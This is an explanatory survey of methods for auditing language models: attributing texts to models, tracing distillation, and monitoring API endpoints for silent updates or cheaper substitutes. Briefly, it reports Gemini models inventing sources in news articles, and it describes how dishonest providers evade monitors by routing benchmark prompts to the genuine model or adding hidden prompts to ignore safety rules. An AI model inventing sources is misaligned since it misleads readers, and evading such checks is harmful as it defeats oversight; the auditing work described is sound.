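A model that looks for differences will usually report some, whether or not they are real. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models search for patterns in two text tasks and three image tasks. In one text task, the model had to find dishes for which another model writes longer recipes in French than in English. After testing each reported pattern on 100 new queries, the researchers estimated that between 40% and 95% of the patterns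 were false, depending on the method.

Madras and colleagues reduced the share of false discoveries to around their target of 10% by saving half the queries for testing the hypotheses, then applying a variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that remains valid when the tests are related. However, the methods then found 36% fewer true patterns with the same number of queries. Another method, which adjusts to the number of hypotheses it has tested, found more true patterns at the same target.

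Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built similar checks into their discovery method. One model proposes a difference after reading about 20 pairs of responses. A second model then scores new responses for that difference without knowing which model wrote them, and the software keeps only the differences that pass a Benjamini–Hochberg test. To test the method, they secretly gave one copy of a model a persona and compared it with an unchanged copy, using prompts about other subjects. With 36 personas and four runs each, the method identified the persona from at least one group of prompts in every run, and from 65% of the groups on average. However, a persona in the instructions affects nearly every response, so it is much easier to find than an occasional mention of goblins.

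Rare habits are still hard to detect with any of these methods. Suppose 5% of Nerdy responses mentioned goblins and the rate elsewhere was 78 times lower. A sample of 1,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses would include about 25 Nerdy ones, and only about two of the 1,000 would mention goblins, too few for any method to reliably distinguish from chance. In a sample of 1,000 Nerdy responses, about 50 would mention them, so an auditor has a much better chance of finding the habit by comparing the outputs of each setting separately.

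## Identifying which model wrote a text, or taught its writer

Patterns in a model's writing can help identify it. An editor may want to know which model wrote a batch of submissions, and a customer may want to check that a paid service runs the model it advertises. Researchers call this model attribution. A developer may also suspect that a competitor has trained a model on the outputs of the developer's model, a practice called distillation. The model being trained is the student, and the model that supplies the outputs is the teacher.

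The methods differ mainly in how much sample text they need. Burrows's Delta needs enough text from each candidate to measure how often that candidate uses particular words. A trained classifier works best with thousands of examples from each. The most capable current language models can often identify the company whose model wrote a text without any examples.

### Burrows's Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows published Delta, a method for identifying a text's likely author, in 2002. The auditor finds the most common words in the whole collection, often 100 or more, and measures how often each occurs in the unknown text and in each candidate's writing. Converting these rates to z-scores, as in Biber's method, keeps very common words such as "the" from dominating the result.

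Delta is the average absolute difference between the two sets of z-scores:

$$\Delta(T, M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| z_i(T) - z_i(M) \right|,$$

where $T$ is the unknown text, $M$ is a candidate model and $n$ is the number of words. The candidate with the lowest Delta is the best match.

Suppose an auditor uses only three words, and their z-scores in the unknown text are 1, −1 and 2. The first word is therefore one standard deviation more common than average, and the second is one less common. Model A's scores are 0, 0 and 1, and model B's are 2, −1 and 2. Then

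$$\Delta_A = \frac{1 + 1 + 1}{3} = 1.0 \qquad \Delta_B = \frac{1 + 0 + 0}{3} = 0.33,$$

so model B is nearer.

A comparison always produces a nearest candidate, even if none of the candidates wrote the text. An auditor can judge whether the match is close enough by comparing its distance with the distance between two samples from the same model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, measured such distances for 34 models from 11 companies, using the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and layout. They split each model's texts into two random halves, which were about 0.2 apart. Every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was nearest to another model from the same company, in stories, news articles and opinion pieces alike.

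Those distances came from averages over up to 25 texts of each kind. A single text gives a much noisier result. If a model uses a word 5 times per 1,000 words, a 500-word text will contain it 2.5 times on average, but could easily contain it once or four times, for a measured rate of 2 or 8 per 1,000. Over 25 texts of 1,000 words each, the total count would typically be within 11 of the expected 125, or about 4.6 to 5.4 per 1,000.

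### Trained classifiers

Delta gives every word the same weight, although some words are much better clues than others. A classifier learns from examples which clues to rely on. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested this on five chat models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They gave each model the same 11,000 prompts and used 10,000 of the responses to train the classifier, a language model adapted for sorting texts. On the remaining responses, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

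In a separate test with four small open models, a classifier trained on one collection of prompts scored between 89.9% and 98.9% on three others, so the method does not depend on memorising one kind of conversation. Accuracy also fell only slightly when the prompt restricted the form of the models' answers, from 96.3% to 93.0% when it limited them to a paragraph of 100 words, and to 91.4% when it banned lists, bold type and other formatting.

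Closely related models were harder to tell apart. With four sizes of Qwen2.5, which share much of their training, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Temperature settings were even harder to identify. A classifier choosing among five temperatures was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An auditor who finds a clear difference between two sets of responses can therefore be fairly confident that temperature alone didn't cause it.

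### What shuffling and translation show

To find out which clues the classifier used, Sun and colleagues altered the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version. The table also includes four base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, which continued passages of web text.

| What the classifier received | Five chat models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Full response | 97.1% | 87.3% |
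| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text masked | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 44.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% |

The result for shuffled words shows that a chat model's vocabulary is usually enough to identify it, even without grammar or the order of the argument. Some of the clues were ordinary words such as "the", "and", "to" and "of", which Claude used much less than the other chat models. A simple classifier that counted only single words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy, and its best clues included "certainly" and "such as" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

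The clues also overlap. Formatting alone gave 73.1% accuracy, but removing both formatting and punctuation lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, because the words were informative enough on their own. So a small drop after removing a feature doesn't mean the feature is a poor clue.

Accuracy was still 91.8% after the responses were translated into Chinese. Sun and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the meaning of the responses. That is probably part of the explanation, but a translation can also preserve form, such as the length, the order of the points and the number of list items, and "certainly" has Chinese equivalents. The summaries are better evidence about content, because summarizing a response in one paragraph removes most of its layout and much of its phrasing. Accuracy on the summaries was far lower, but still nearly three times the rate for guessing.

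Each classifier in these tests was trained on responses altered in the same way as the ones it was tested on. A classifier trained only on original responses might do much worse on a paraphrase, particularly one by an unfamiliar model, so the tests don't show that paraphrasing would fail to disguise a text in practice.

High accuracy also doesn't prove that form alone identifies a model, because even when models are given the same prompts, their answers can still differ in content. If one model always mentioned freezing leftover rice and another always mentioned reheating it, a classifier could tell them apart perfectly from the advice alone.

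The formatting test comes closest to isolating form, since the classifier saw headings, lists and bold type but none of the words. Its 73.1% shows that form carries a good deal of information by itself. But formatting isn't completely separate from content, because a response with a block of code is probably about programming. An auditor who needs a stricter test could give each model the same list of facts to present, then compare only function words, grammatical tags and layout.

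### Language models as readers

Desai and colleagues found in November 2026 that the best language models had become very good at identifying who wrote a text, which researchers used to think models couldn't do reliably. They gave each model a single text and a prompt, with no web access, sample texts or list of candidates. The model had to list its observations, quote the evidence for each, weigh them and give an answer. A model used in this way is called a reader below.

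In the first task, readers decided whether a person or an AI had produced the text. They judged the prose and the ideas separately, because a person can retell a model's story in their own words, and a model can polish a person's essay. Desai and colleagues defined ideas as what the author decided to say, and prose as the words used to say it. They counted a text's organisation among its ideas, whereas an auditor of form would usually count it as form.

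On a sample of 860 documents, two of the readers gave these shares of correct answers:

| Source of the text | Fable 5.2, prose | Fable 5.2, ideas | Gemini 4 Argon, prose | Gemini 4 Argon, ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human prose, human ideas | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Human prose, AI ideas | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 30.0% |
| AI prose, AI ideas | 96.5% | 89.2% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| AI prose, human ideas | 81.2% | 99.3% | 76.9% | 98.0% |

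When a person retold a model's ideas, Argon usually attributed both the ideas and the prose to a person. Fable 5.2 rarely made that mistake. Both readers were worst at judging who wrote the prose when a model had rewritten or polished a person's text, partly because the benchmark labels even lightly edited text as AI prose. In the most lightly edited version of one dataset, the model changed a median of only 2% of the words.

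Human writing was rarely mistaken for AI writing. On a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged the prose of one of 9,687 human documents as AI, and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none. Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, but no one had independently verified who wrote them.

When Desai and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol only who had the ideas in a text, it wrongly answered AI for 22.9% of human texts. The error rate fell to 2.2% when the prompt included definitions, asked for structured reasoning, and asked about the prose and ideas together. A teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot and asks whether AI wrote it could therefore get much less reliable answers than the study did.

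The second task was to name the model that wrote each text. Desai and colleagues collected 2,542 English texts from 34 models, each of which wrote stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same prompts. The table shows how often each reader named the right laboratory (the company that developed the model) and how often it named the exact model.

| Reader | Laboratory: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Laboratory: other eight | Exact model |
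|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The three best readers thus identified the three largest laboratories at least about 98% of the time, without the thousands of examples that a classifier needs. Opus 5.5 did equally well on opinion pieces in seven other languages, including Hindi and Japanese.

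Despite the figure of 99.8%, Fable 5.2 can often be wrong when it attributes a text to one of these laboratories. It attributed 587 texts to Anthropic, but Anthropic's models had written only 297 of them. The other 290 came from the eight smaller laboratories and made up about 18% of the 1,569 texts from those laboratories in the test. The share of correct attributions depends on the mix of texts in the collection. In a collection with 500 texts by Anthropic's models and 100 by the same mix of smaller laboratories' models, Fable 5.2 would attribute about 515 texts to Anthropic and be right for 96% of those.

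The readers almost never identified a recent model exactly. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from the 24 models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same laboratory instead. A reader can recognise a familiar style in a new model's text, but its training may have included little about that model's name and particular habits.

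The explanations suggest which clues the readers used. They associated GPT models with hedged claims, one-line paragraphs and a missing comma before "and" in lists. They associated Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with stacked adjectives, a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks, and invented sources in news articles. These clues involve both form and content. A model's explanation is weak evidence of what determined its answer, and a better test would be to change the quotation marks or dashes and ask again.

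Only 29 of the 973 texts from the three largest laboratories had fewer than 500 words, so the results may not apply to short chat replies. The ability to identify a text's writer also threatens human anonymity, since Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 unpublished, anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference.

### Tracing a student to its teacher

An auditor can find a teacher model's style in a student only if training transfers style, which Sun and colleagues tested in two ways. They first fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. After this training, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on responses by Llama and another on responses by Gemma. A classifier could tell these two copies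 apart 98.9% of the time.

Identifying an unknown teacher is harder. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher from the student's outputs. They trained each student from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using one of five teachers: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral or Gemma 2 9B. The tasks were summarising, answering questions and following general instructions.

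They first measured how similar the student's texts were to each teacher's, using both shared words and a score for similarity of meaning. Neither measure was reliable. On one set of science questions, a student of Llama 3 8B had a meaning score of 0.65 with its real teacher but 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. Overall, the similarity score ranked the true teacher above another candidate about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. One likely reason is that the student and all five teachers answered the same questions, so their texts shared most of their subject matter.

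The second approach measured perplexity, on the theory that a teacher should predict its own student's writing well. This also failed. For example, Gemma had a much higher perplexity on film summaries by its own student than on those by other teachers' students. Perplexity reflects everything that affects how predictable a text is, including its subject and any clumsy sentences a small student writes, and these effects can easily hide the teacher's influence.

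Wadhwa and colleagues had more success with syntactic templates. They took the 50 most common sequences of four part-of-speech tags in the teachers' texts and recorded which ones each text contained. A simple classifier learned to recognise the teachers from these records, and the researchers then applied it to the students' texts. For comparison, they trained one classifier on runs of one to four words and another based on BERT, an older language model. These are the shares of correct answers, with 0.20 expected from guessing:

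| Task | Templates | Word runs | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Medical summaries | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Film-review summaries | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Science questions | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Questions about quantities and relationships | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| General instructions | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Templates did best on six of the seven tasks, though often by a small margin. Word runs did slightly better on the seventh, general instructions. Templates may be useful because they depend less on the topic. A student model can take its nouns from the article it is summarising and still arrange them in its teacher's usual sentence patterns.

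An accuracy of 0.55 is too low to identify the teacher from a single text, but an investigator could collect many texts from the same student. Suppose the classifier is right for 11 of 20 texts and its errors are spread evenly over the other four teachers. The true teacher would get 11 votes and each of the others about two. But the errors may be uneven. An average of 0.55 could also mean that the classifier recognises three teachers' students 90% of the time and the other two teachers' students almost never. If the student came from one of those two teachers, collecting more texts would make the investigator more confident in the wrong answer.

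The experiment was also simpler than a real investigation. The true teacher was always one of the five candidates, and each student had only one teacher. A company might combine the outputs of several teachers with its own data, then continue training in ways that obscure the teachers' styles. Wadhwa and colleagues say that the practical value of these accuracies is unclear.

An investigator who can run the models can also measure how probable a text is under each one. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this for each sentence of a distilled model's answer, using the teacher, the student before distillation and the distilled model. If a sentence is much more probable under the teacher than under the original student, the student probably learned it from the teacher. This comparison helps to remove the general differences in predictability that make a single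 perplexity hard to interpret. But the method was designed to study what a known teacher had passed on, and it requires access to the student as it was before distillation. An outsider who suspects a competitor usually has only the finished model's texts.

### Why Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 resemble Claude

The readers' mistakes in naming laboratories led Desai and colleagues to consider distillation in commercial models. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, and at least 89% of those by GLM-5.3, from Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory. Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6, but never for K3, which suggests that Kimi's style changed between releases. GLM doesn't allow the same comparison, because Fable 5.2 seldom recognised Zhipu's earlier models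 either.

Other new models resembled GPT. All three readers attributed most texts by two Qwen3.8 models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and MiniMax's M3 to GPT. But Fable 5.2, one of the readers, named Alibaba for at least 80% of the texts from each of three earlier Qwen models.

Distillation is one possible explanation, but readers might also name a familiar model when they don't recognise the real one. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of a classifier's training, the classifier labelled 82.8% of Grok-2's responses as ChatGPT. It could only choose among the models in its training data, so the labels showed which of those was the closest match, not that Grok had learned from ChatGPT. The readers in the 2026 study could name any model, but they also seemed to prefer familiar ones. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed 88% and 93% of texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, even though they found far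 fewer of Claude's traits in those texts than in K3's.

Desai and colleagues tested this explanation with Burrows's Delta, which compares rates of words and other features, so a laboratory's fame and the date of a reader's training can't affect it. By this measure, the closer a model was to Claude relative to GPT, the more of its texts the readers attributed to Claude. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If the readers had been naming Claude regardless of how the texts were written, this correlation should have been weak.

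The distances were also small. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and most of the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were between 0.21 and 0.24 from the nearest model from the three largest laboratories. Two halves of the same model's texts were about 0.2 apart, and earlier Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models were at least 0.27 from their nearest match. So the newest models had become more like Claude or GPT, and falling back on a known name can't be the whole explanation.

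The resemblance might still come from a general trend toward dense writing, which uses fewer tokens but is harder to read. Recent models from several laboratories write this way, with features such as long strings of nouns. To account for this, Desai and colleagues measured six features of dense writing and used them to predict each of Delta's features. They then subtracted the predicted part and recalculated the distances. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still nearest to a Claude model in all three kinds of writing.

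The correction reduced Kimi K3's shift towards Claude to 48% of its original size. GLM-5.3 kept 71% of its shift, and the shifts of the newest Qwen and MiniMax models towards GPT hardly changed. Dense writing may therefore account for about half of Kimi K3's movement towards Claude. The correction could be too strong, because if a student learned a dense style from Claude, the correction would remove that evidence along with the general trend. It could also be too weak if recent models share other habits that the six measures don't capture.

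### What style can show about training

A close match in style between two models, especially one that appears suddenly in a new release, is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish how the resemblance came about. A laboratory can pick up another model's style by deliberately collecting its outputs or by training on web pages that contain them. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31.1% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026. Two laboratories might also use the same published set of model responses, or hire raters with similar tastes. An investigator can't determine from style alone whether a company broke a supplier's terms, or how many responses it used.

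Desai and colleagues summarise other evidence about Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had run a campaign to extract Claude's outputs between May and July 2026, and Kimi K3 came out in July. US government agencies said in a joint advisory that Moonshot had trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also reported a 17-day campaign by Zhipu in June and July, shortly before GLM-5.3 came out in August. These reports and the change in style support each other, but the reports are accusations, and Anthropic has a commercial interest. The style study doesn't test the claims about who sent the requests or what went into training.

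Elon Musk, xAI's founder, testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. This fits the readers' tendency to attribute Grok 4.7's texts to GPT, but it doesn't establish how much of Grok 4.7's style came from OpenAI's models. Records of the requests and the training data would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI likewise needed its own training records to explain the goblins.

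A model can also learn from a teacher without writing like it. Many laboratories distil models to improve their coding or reasoning, which may leave little trace in a short story. Anthropic reported more exchanges with Claude from Alibaba than from any other laboratory, and said Alibaba had used them to distil Claude into Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Yet Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 89% of Qwen3.6 27B's texts to Alibaba. If Anthropic's report is right, an investigator who relied on these attributions would have wrongly concluded that Qwen3.6 27B was not distilled from Claude.

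## Detecting that a service has changed or replaced its model

A customer who pays for a particular model usually sees only its name and its responses. If the responses change, the likely reasons are that the developer updated the model and kept the name, the provider is serving a different model from the one it advertises, or users are asking for different things. An auditor who counts more bullet points this month than last can't tell from the count which of these happened.

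Some developers openly update models without renaming them. Xiaomi's changelog, *Model Release*, lists updates to its model mimo-v2-flash on 12 January and 4 February 2026, and notes that the February update did not change the name. After that update, the model used 14% to 30% fewer tokens on four benchmarks than the original release. Most of those tokens were reasoning that the model writes before its answer, so a monitor that measured only the answers might have missed the difference.

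Xiaomi also redirects old names to new models. According to Xiaomi's *Model Deprecation*, requests for mimo-v2-flash went to mimo-v2.5 from 18 June 2026. The name had therefore stood for four different models in about six months. On 14 October, Xiaomi redirected mimo-v2.5 to mimo-v2.6-flash and mimo-v2.5-pro to mimo-v2.6-pro, so programs that still used the old names got responses from newer models even if their owners had changed nothing. The old names stopped working a week later. For mimo-v2.5 customers who had set no length limit, the redirect also raised the default maximum from 32,768 tokens to 131,072.

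Xiaomi announced these changes, but a secret replacement could shift the responses in the same way. An auditor who sees a shift should read the provider's release notes first, but can't rule out a change just because the notes don't list one.

### A basic monitor

A simple monitor sends the same prompts with the same settings on a schedule, such as once a day, and also takes a random sample of the responses that real users receive. For both sets of responses, a program measures a few features, such as length, list items and opening praise, and compares them with their values from a reference period when the service was behaving acceptably.

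The auditor then needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose the daily average over 30 ordinary days was 3.0 list items per 100 words, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An alarm set at three standard deviations from that average would go off above 3.6 or below 2.4. If the daily averages follow a normal curve, chance alone would trigger it on about 0.27% of days, or about once a year. A threshold at the usual 5% level would give about 18 false alarms a year for each feature. Even the stricter threshold would give about 40 a year if the auditor tracked 40 features, because each feature is a separate test.

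When an alarm goes off, a person reads some of the new responses next to old ones. The reader may find that the model really has started writing more lists, or that a change in formatting marks has made the counting program miscount.

Comparing the two sets of responses helps to narrow down the cause:

| Fixed prompts | Live responses | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The provider changed the model or its settings |
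| Unchanged | Changed | Users' requests changed, or the model changed on subjects that the fixed prompts don't cover |
| Changed | Unchanged | The model changed, but mainly on requests like the fixed prompts, or a change in users' requests hid the effect |

### How many responses a monitor needs

Common features need few responses, but rare phrases need many. Suppose that the 175% rise in ChatGPT's use of "goblin" started from 0.1% of responses, which would take it to 0.275%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise, which statisticians call 80% power, using a test at the 5% level. The number of responses needed in each period is approximately

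$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new rates. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.000999 + 0.002742)}{0.00175^2} \approx 9{,}600.$$

In 9,600 responses, the auditor would expect about 10 to contain the phrase before the rise and 26 after it. In 1,000 responses, they would expect about one before and three after, a difference that could easily arise by chance even if the rate had not changed.

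Detecting a change takes far fewer responses if the phrase is more common. A rise from 1% to 2.75% has the same ratio but needs only about 940 responses per period. Smaller changes take far more responses, with an increase from 0.1% to 0.15% requiring about 78,000 per period.

Live traffic is usually the better source for rare phrases. Getting 9,600 responses from 100 fixed prompts would require running each prompt 96 times, and the responses would still cover only 100 topics. The calculation also assumes that the auditor already has the phrase on a list.

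### When the requests change

Live traffic has the disadvantage that users change what they ask for. Suppose a model puts a list in 60% of its answers to how-to questions and 10% of its replies in casual conversation. In March, each kind of request makes up half the traffic. In April, how-to questions make up 80%. The table shows how many of 1,000 responses would contain a list if the model stayed the same, and if an update cut the share of how-to answers with lists to 40%.

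| Period | How-to answers with a list | Casual replies with a list | All responses with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 300 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 35% |
| April, same model | 480 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 50% |
| April, updated model | 320 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 34% |

With a new mix of requests and the same model, the share of responses with lists rises by 15 percentage points. With the new mix and the updated model, the overall share hardly changes, even though the updated model uses a third fewer lists in how-to answers. A change in the mix of requests can therefore look like a change in the model or hide one.

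The auditor can correct for this by sorting requests into types and applying the old mix to the new rates:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \sum_g w_g\, r_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of type $g$ in the reference period and $r_g$ is the new rate for that type. For the unchanged model, this gives $0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 35\%$, the same as in March. For the updated model, it gives $0.5 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 25\%$, which reveals the drop.

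The correction is only as good as the sorting. How-to questions could shift from recipes to software installation, which needs more steps, and the adjusted rate would still rise. Sorting also requires a person or a program to read each request. Fixed prompts avoid both problems because the requests never change.

### One model, several providers

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor that uses only fixed prompts. It treats each endpoint (an address where a provider serves a model) as a black box. To take one fingerprint, the monitor sends 800 short requests, repeating each prompt many times, and keeps only the first token of each response. It converts each token to a list of numbers so that it can measure the distance between any two tokens.

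For each prompt, the monitor compares an old set of tokens $X$ with a new set $Y$ by their energy distance:

$$E = 2\,\overline{d}(X,Y) - \overline{d}(X,X') - \overline{d}(Y,Y'),$$

where $\overline{d}$ is the average distance between a token from one set and a token from the other, and $X'$ and $Y'$ are second draws from the same sets. Suppose every response to a prompt begins with "Yes" or "Sure", and these are a distance of 1 apart. If "Yes" makes up 80% of the old set and 50% of the new one, the average distance is 0.5 between the sets, 0.32 within the old set and 0.5 within the new one. The energy distance is $1 - 0.32 - 0.5 = 0.18$. If both sets had the same proportions, it would be zero.

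The monitor adds up the distances for all prompts. To test whether chance could explain the total, it pools the old and new tokens for each prompt, splits them at random many times, and records how often a random split gives a total at least as large. It then combines the evidence from successive fingerprints with a method designed for repeated checking, because false alarms would accumulate if it ran a separate 5% test every few hours. After declaring a change, it uses the latest fingerprint as the new reference.

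Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor on their own server. They changed the model family, the model version, the software that runs the model, and the numerical precision of its parameters. The monitor detected each change at the next hourly fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms, but with so few trials the true false-alarm rate could still be well above zero.

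They then monitored Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, a Moonshot model that several companies host. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes. DeepInfra's endpoint was the least stable, and nearly every new fingerprint set off an alarm. Each provider's fingerprints were most similar to its own earlier ones, so a fingerprint could identify which company was serving the model.

An endpoint can be unstable even when it runs the right model. Providers may spread requests over different machines, and small numerical differences between machines can change which token ranks highest. In December 2025, the monitor flagged a change at Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The fingerprints don't measure quality, so Leshin and colleagues' results can't show that DeepInfra's answers were worse than Moonshot's.

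Using only first tokens keeps the monitor cheap, and a typical fingerprint took less than ten minutes. The monitor can detect that responses have started opening with "Great", but it will miss a change in the third paragraph unless the same update also changes how responses begin. It works well for flagging a change, but an auditor needs ordinary feature counts to describe what changed.

### Checking for a substitute

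A stable service may have been running the wrong model from the start. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem of detecting this. Large models are expensive to run, so a provider can save money by advertising one and serving something cheaper. The substitute might be a smaller model, a model from another family, or a quantized version of the advertised model. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory and often makes the model faster, but can reduce quality.

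A dishonest provider can also make the substitution harder to detect by sending only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model, or by recognising well-known test questions and sending those to the genuine one. In the second case, a monitor whose fixed prompts come from a public benchmark would not detect the substitution, so the prompts should look like ordinary requests.

Asking a model to identify itself is little help in detecting a change. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually give their family and developer, but answered direct questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also use a system prompt to instruct the model to claim another identity. In the study, such prompts substantially reduced the accuracy of the answers.

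Cai and colleagues then tried text classifiers, which can distinguish models from different companies almost perfectly. They made two quantized versions of each of four models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B. For each version, they trained classifiers on 10,000 of its responses and 10,000 from the original model, then tested them on 1,000 from each. In 32 tests, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing would give 50%. With 2,000 responses per test, differences that small are about what chance would produce.

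A quantized model thus keeps its style well enough that these classifiers could not detect the change from single responses. An auditor who counts headings and characteristic words is therefore unlikely to detect this kind of substitution. The quantized model's answers may still be worse, since an occasional wrong digit in a calculation would not affect the style.

### Ranking a response among genuine ones

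For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, an auditor can run a genuine copy and compare the service with it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each of 100 ordinary prompts once to the service and 100 times to the local copy. They score every response by how low its tokens rank in the local model's list of likely next tokens. The score is zero if every token is the model's first choice, and less likely choices raise it.

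Next, they find where the service's response ranks among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 93 of them, its rank is 0.93. When both sources run the same model with the same settings, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the service's response is one more draw from the same distribution. If the service runs another model, the ranks tend to bunch up.

The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the bunching:

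$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - u_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}, \qquad u_i = \frac{i - 0.5}{n}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th smallest rank, and $u_i$ is where it would fall if the ranks were evenly spaced. With four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of 0.02. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, which points to a different source.

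Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that replaced anywhere from none to all of their responses, and averaged the test's power over that range. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the average power was between 0.39 and 0.64. For 8-bit versions, it was 0.13 for Llama and 0.05 for both Gemma and Mistral. The test flags 5% of honest services by design, so a power of 0.05 means it flagged the altered services no more often than honest ones. When the provider had secretly added instructions to ignore safety rules, the average power was at least 0.86.

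The test was also run on two real services, Nebius and Novita, which host Llama 3.2 3B. Their responses differed from the local copy's in at least 96% of trials. The test can't show whether the cause was quantization, different settings or another model.

A trivial formatting difference can mislead an audit. Hugging Face's version of Mistral left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character by one position. An older test, which compares responses character by character, therefore flagged the service in every trial. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the older test flagged it in only 21% of trials, close to the 19% for their own test.

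### Allowing for honest differences

Comparing a service with a local copy of its model is fair only if both use the same settings, and providers seldom publish all of theirs. A provider may use a higher temperature, add a short system prompt, or apply a presence penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse words. Given enough responses, a strict test will correctly detect a difference between such a service and the local copy, even though both run the same model.

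The auditor can raise the threshold until no honest setting triggers it, but may then miss a small amount of substitution. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adapted the rank-based test and an older test in this way and ran each with 200 requests. Neither test ever detected a provider that replaced 10% of its short responses with those of a closely related model.

Their own method rests on the observation that an honest setting usually shifts all the responses together, while partial substitution adds a few odd ones. It works as follows:

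1. Send 200 different prompts to the service and collect one response to each.
2. Run the claimed model locally over each response and work out how surprising the text is under that model.
3. Repeat the calculation for every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, and keep the temperature at which the scores come closest to adding up to zero.
4. Count the responses that still score above 3.
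5. Flag the service if the count exceeds a threshold that allows for honest settings.

The score for a response at temperature $T$ is

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \bigl(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal under the model's distribution at that point. If the expected total for a response is 24, with a standard deviation of 6, and the actual total is 45, the score is $(45 - 24)/6 = 3.5$, so the response counts as odd.

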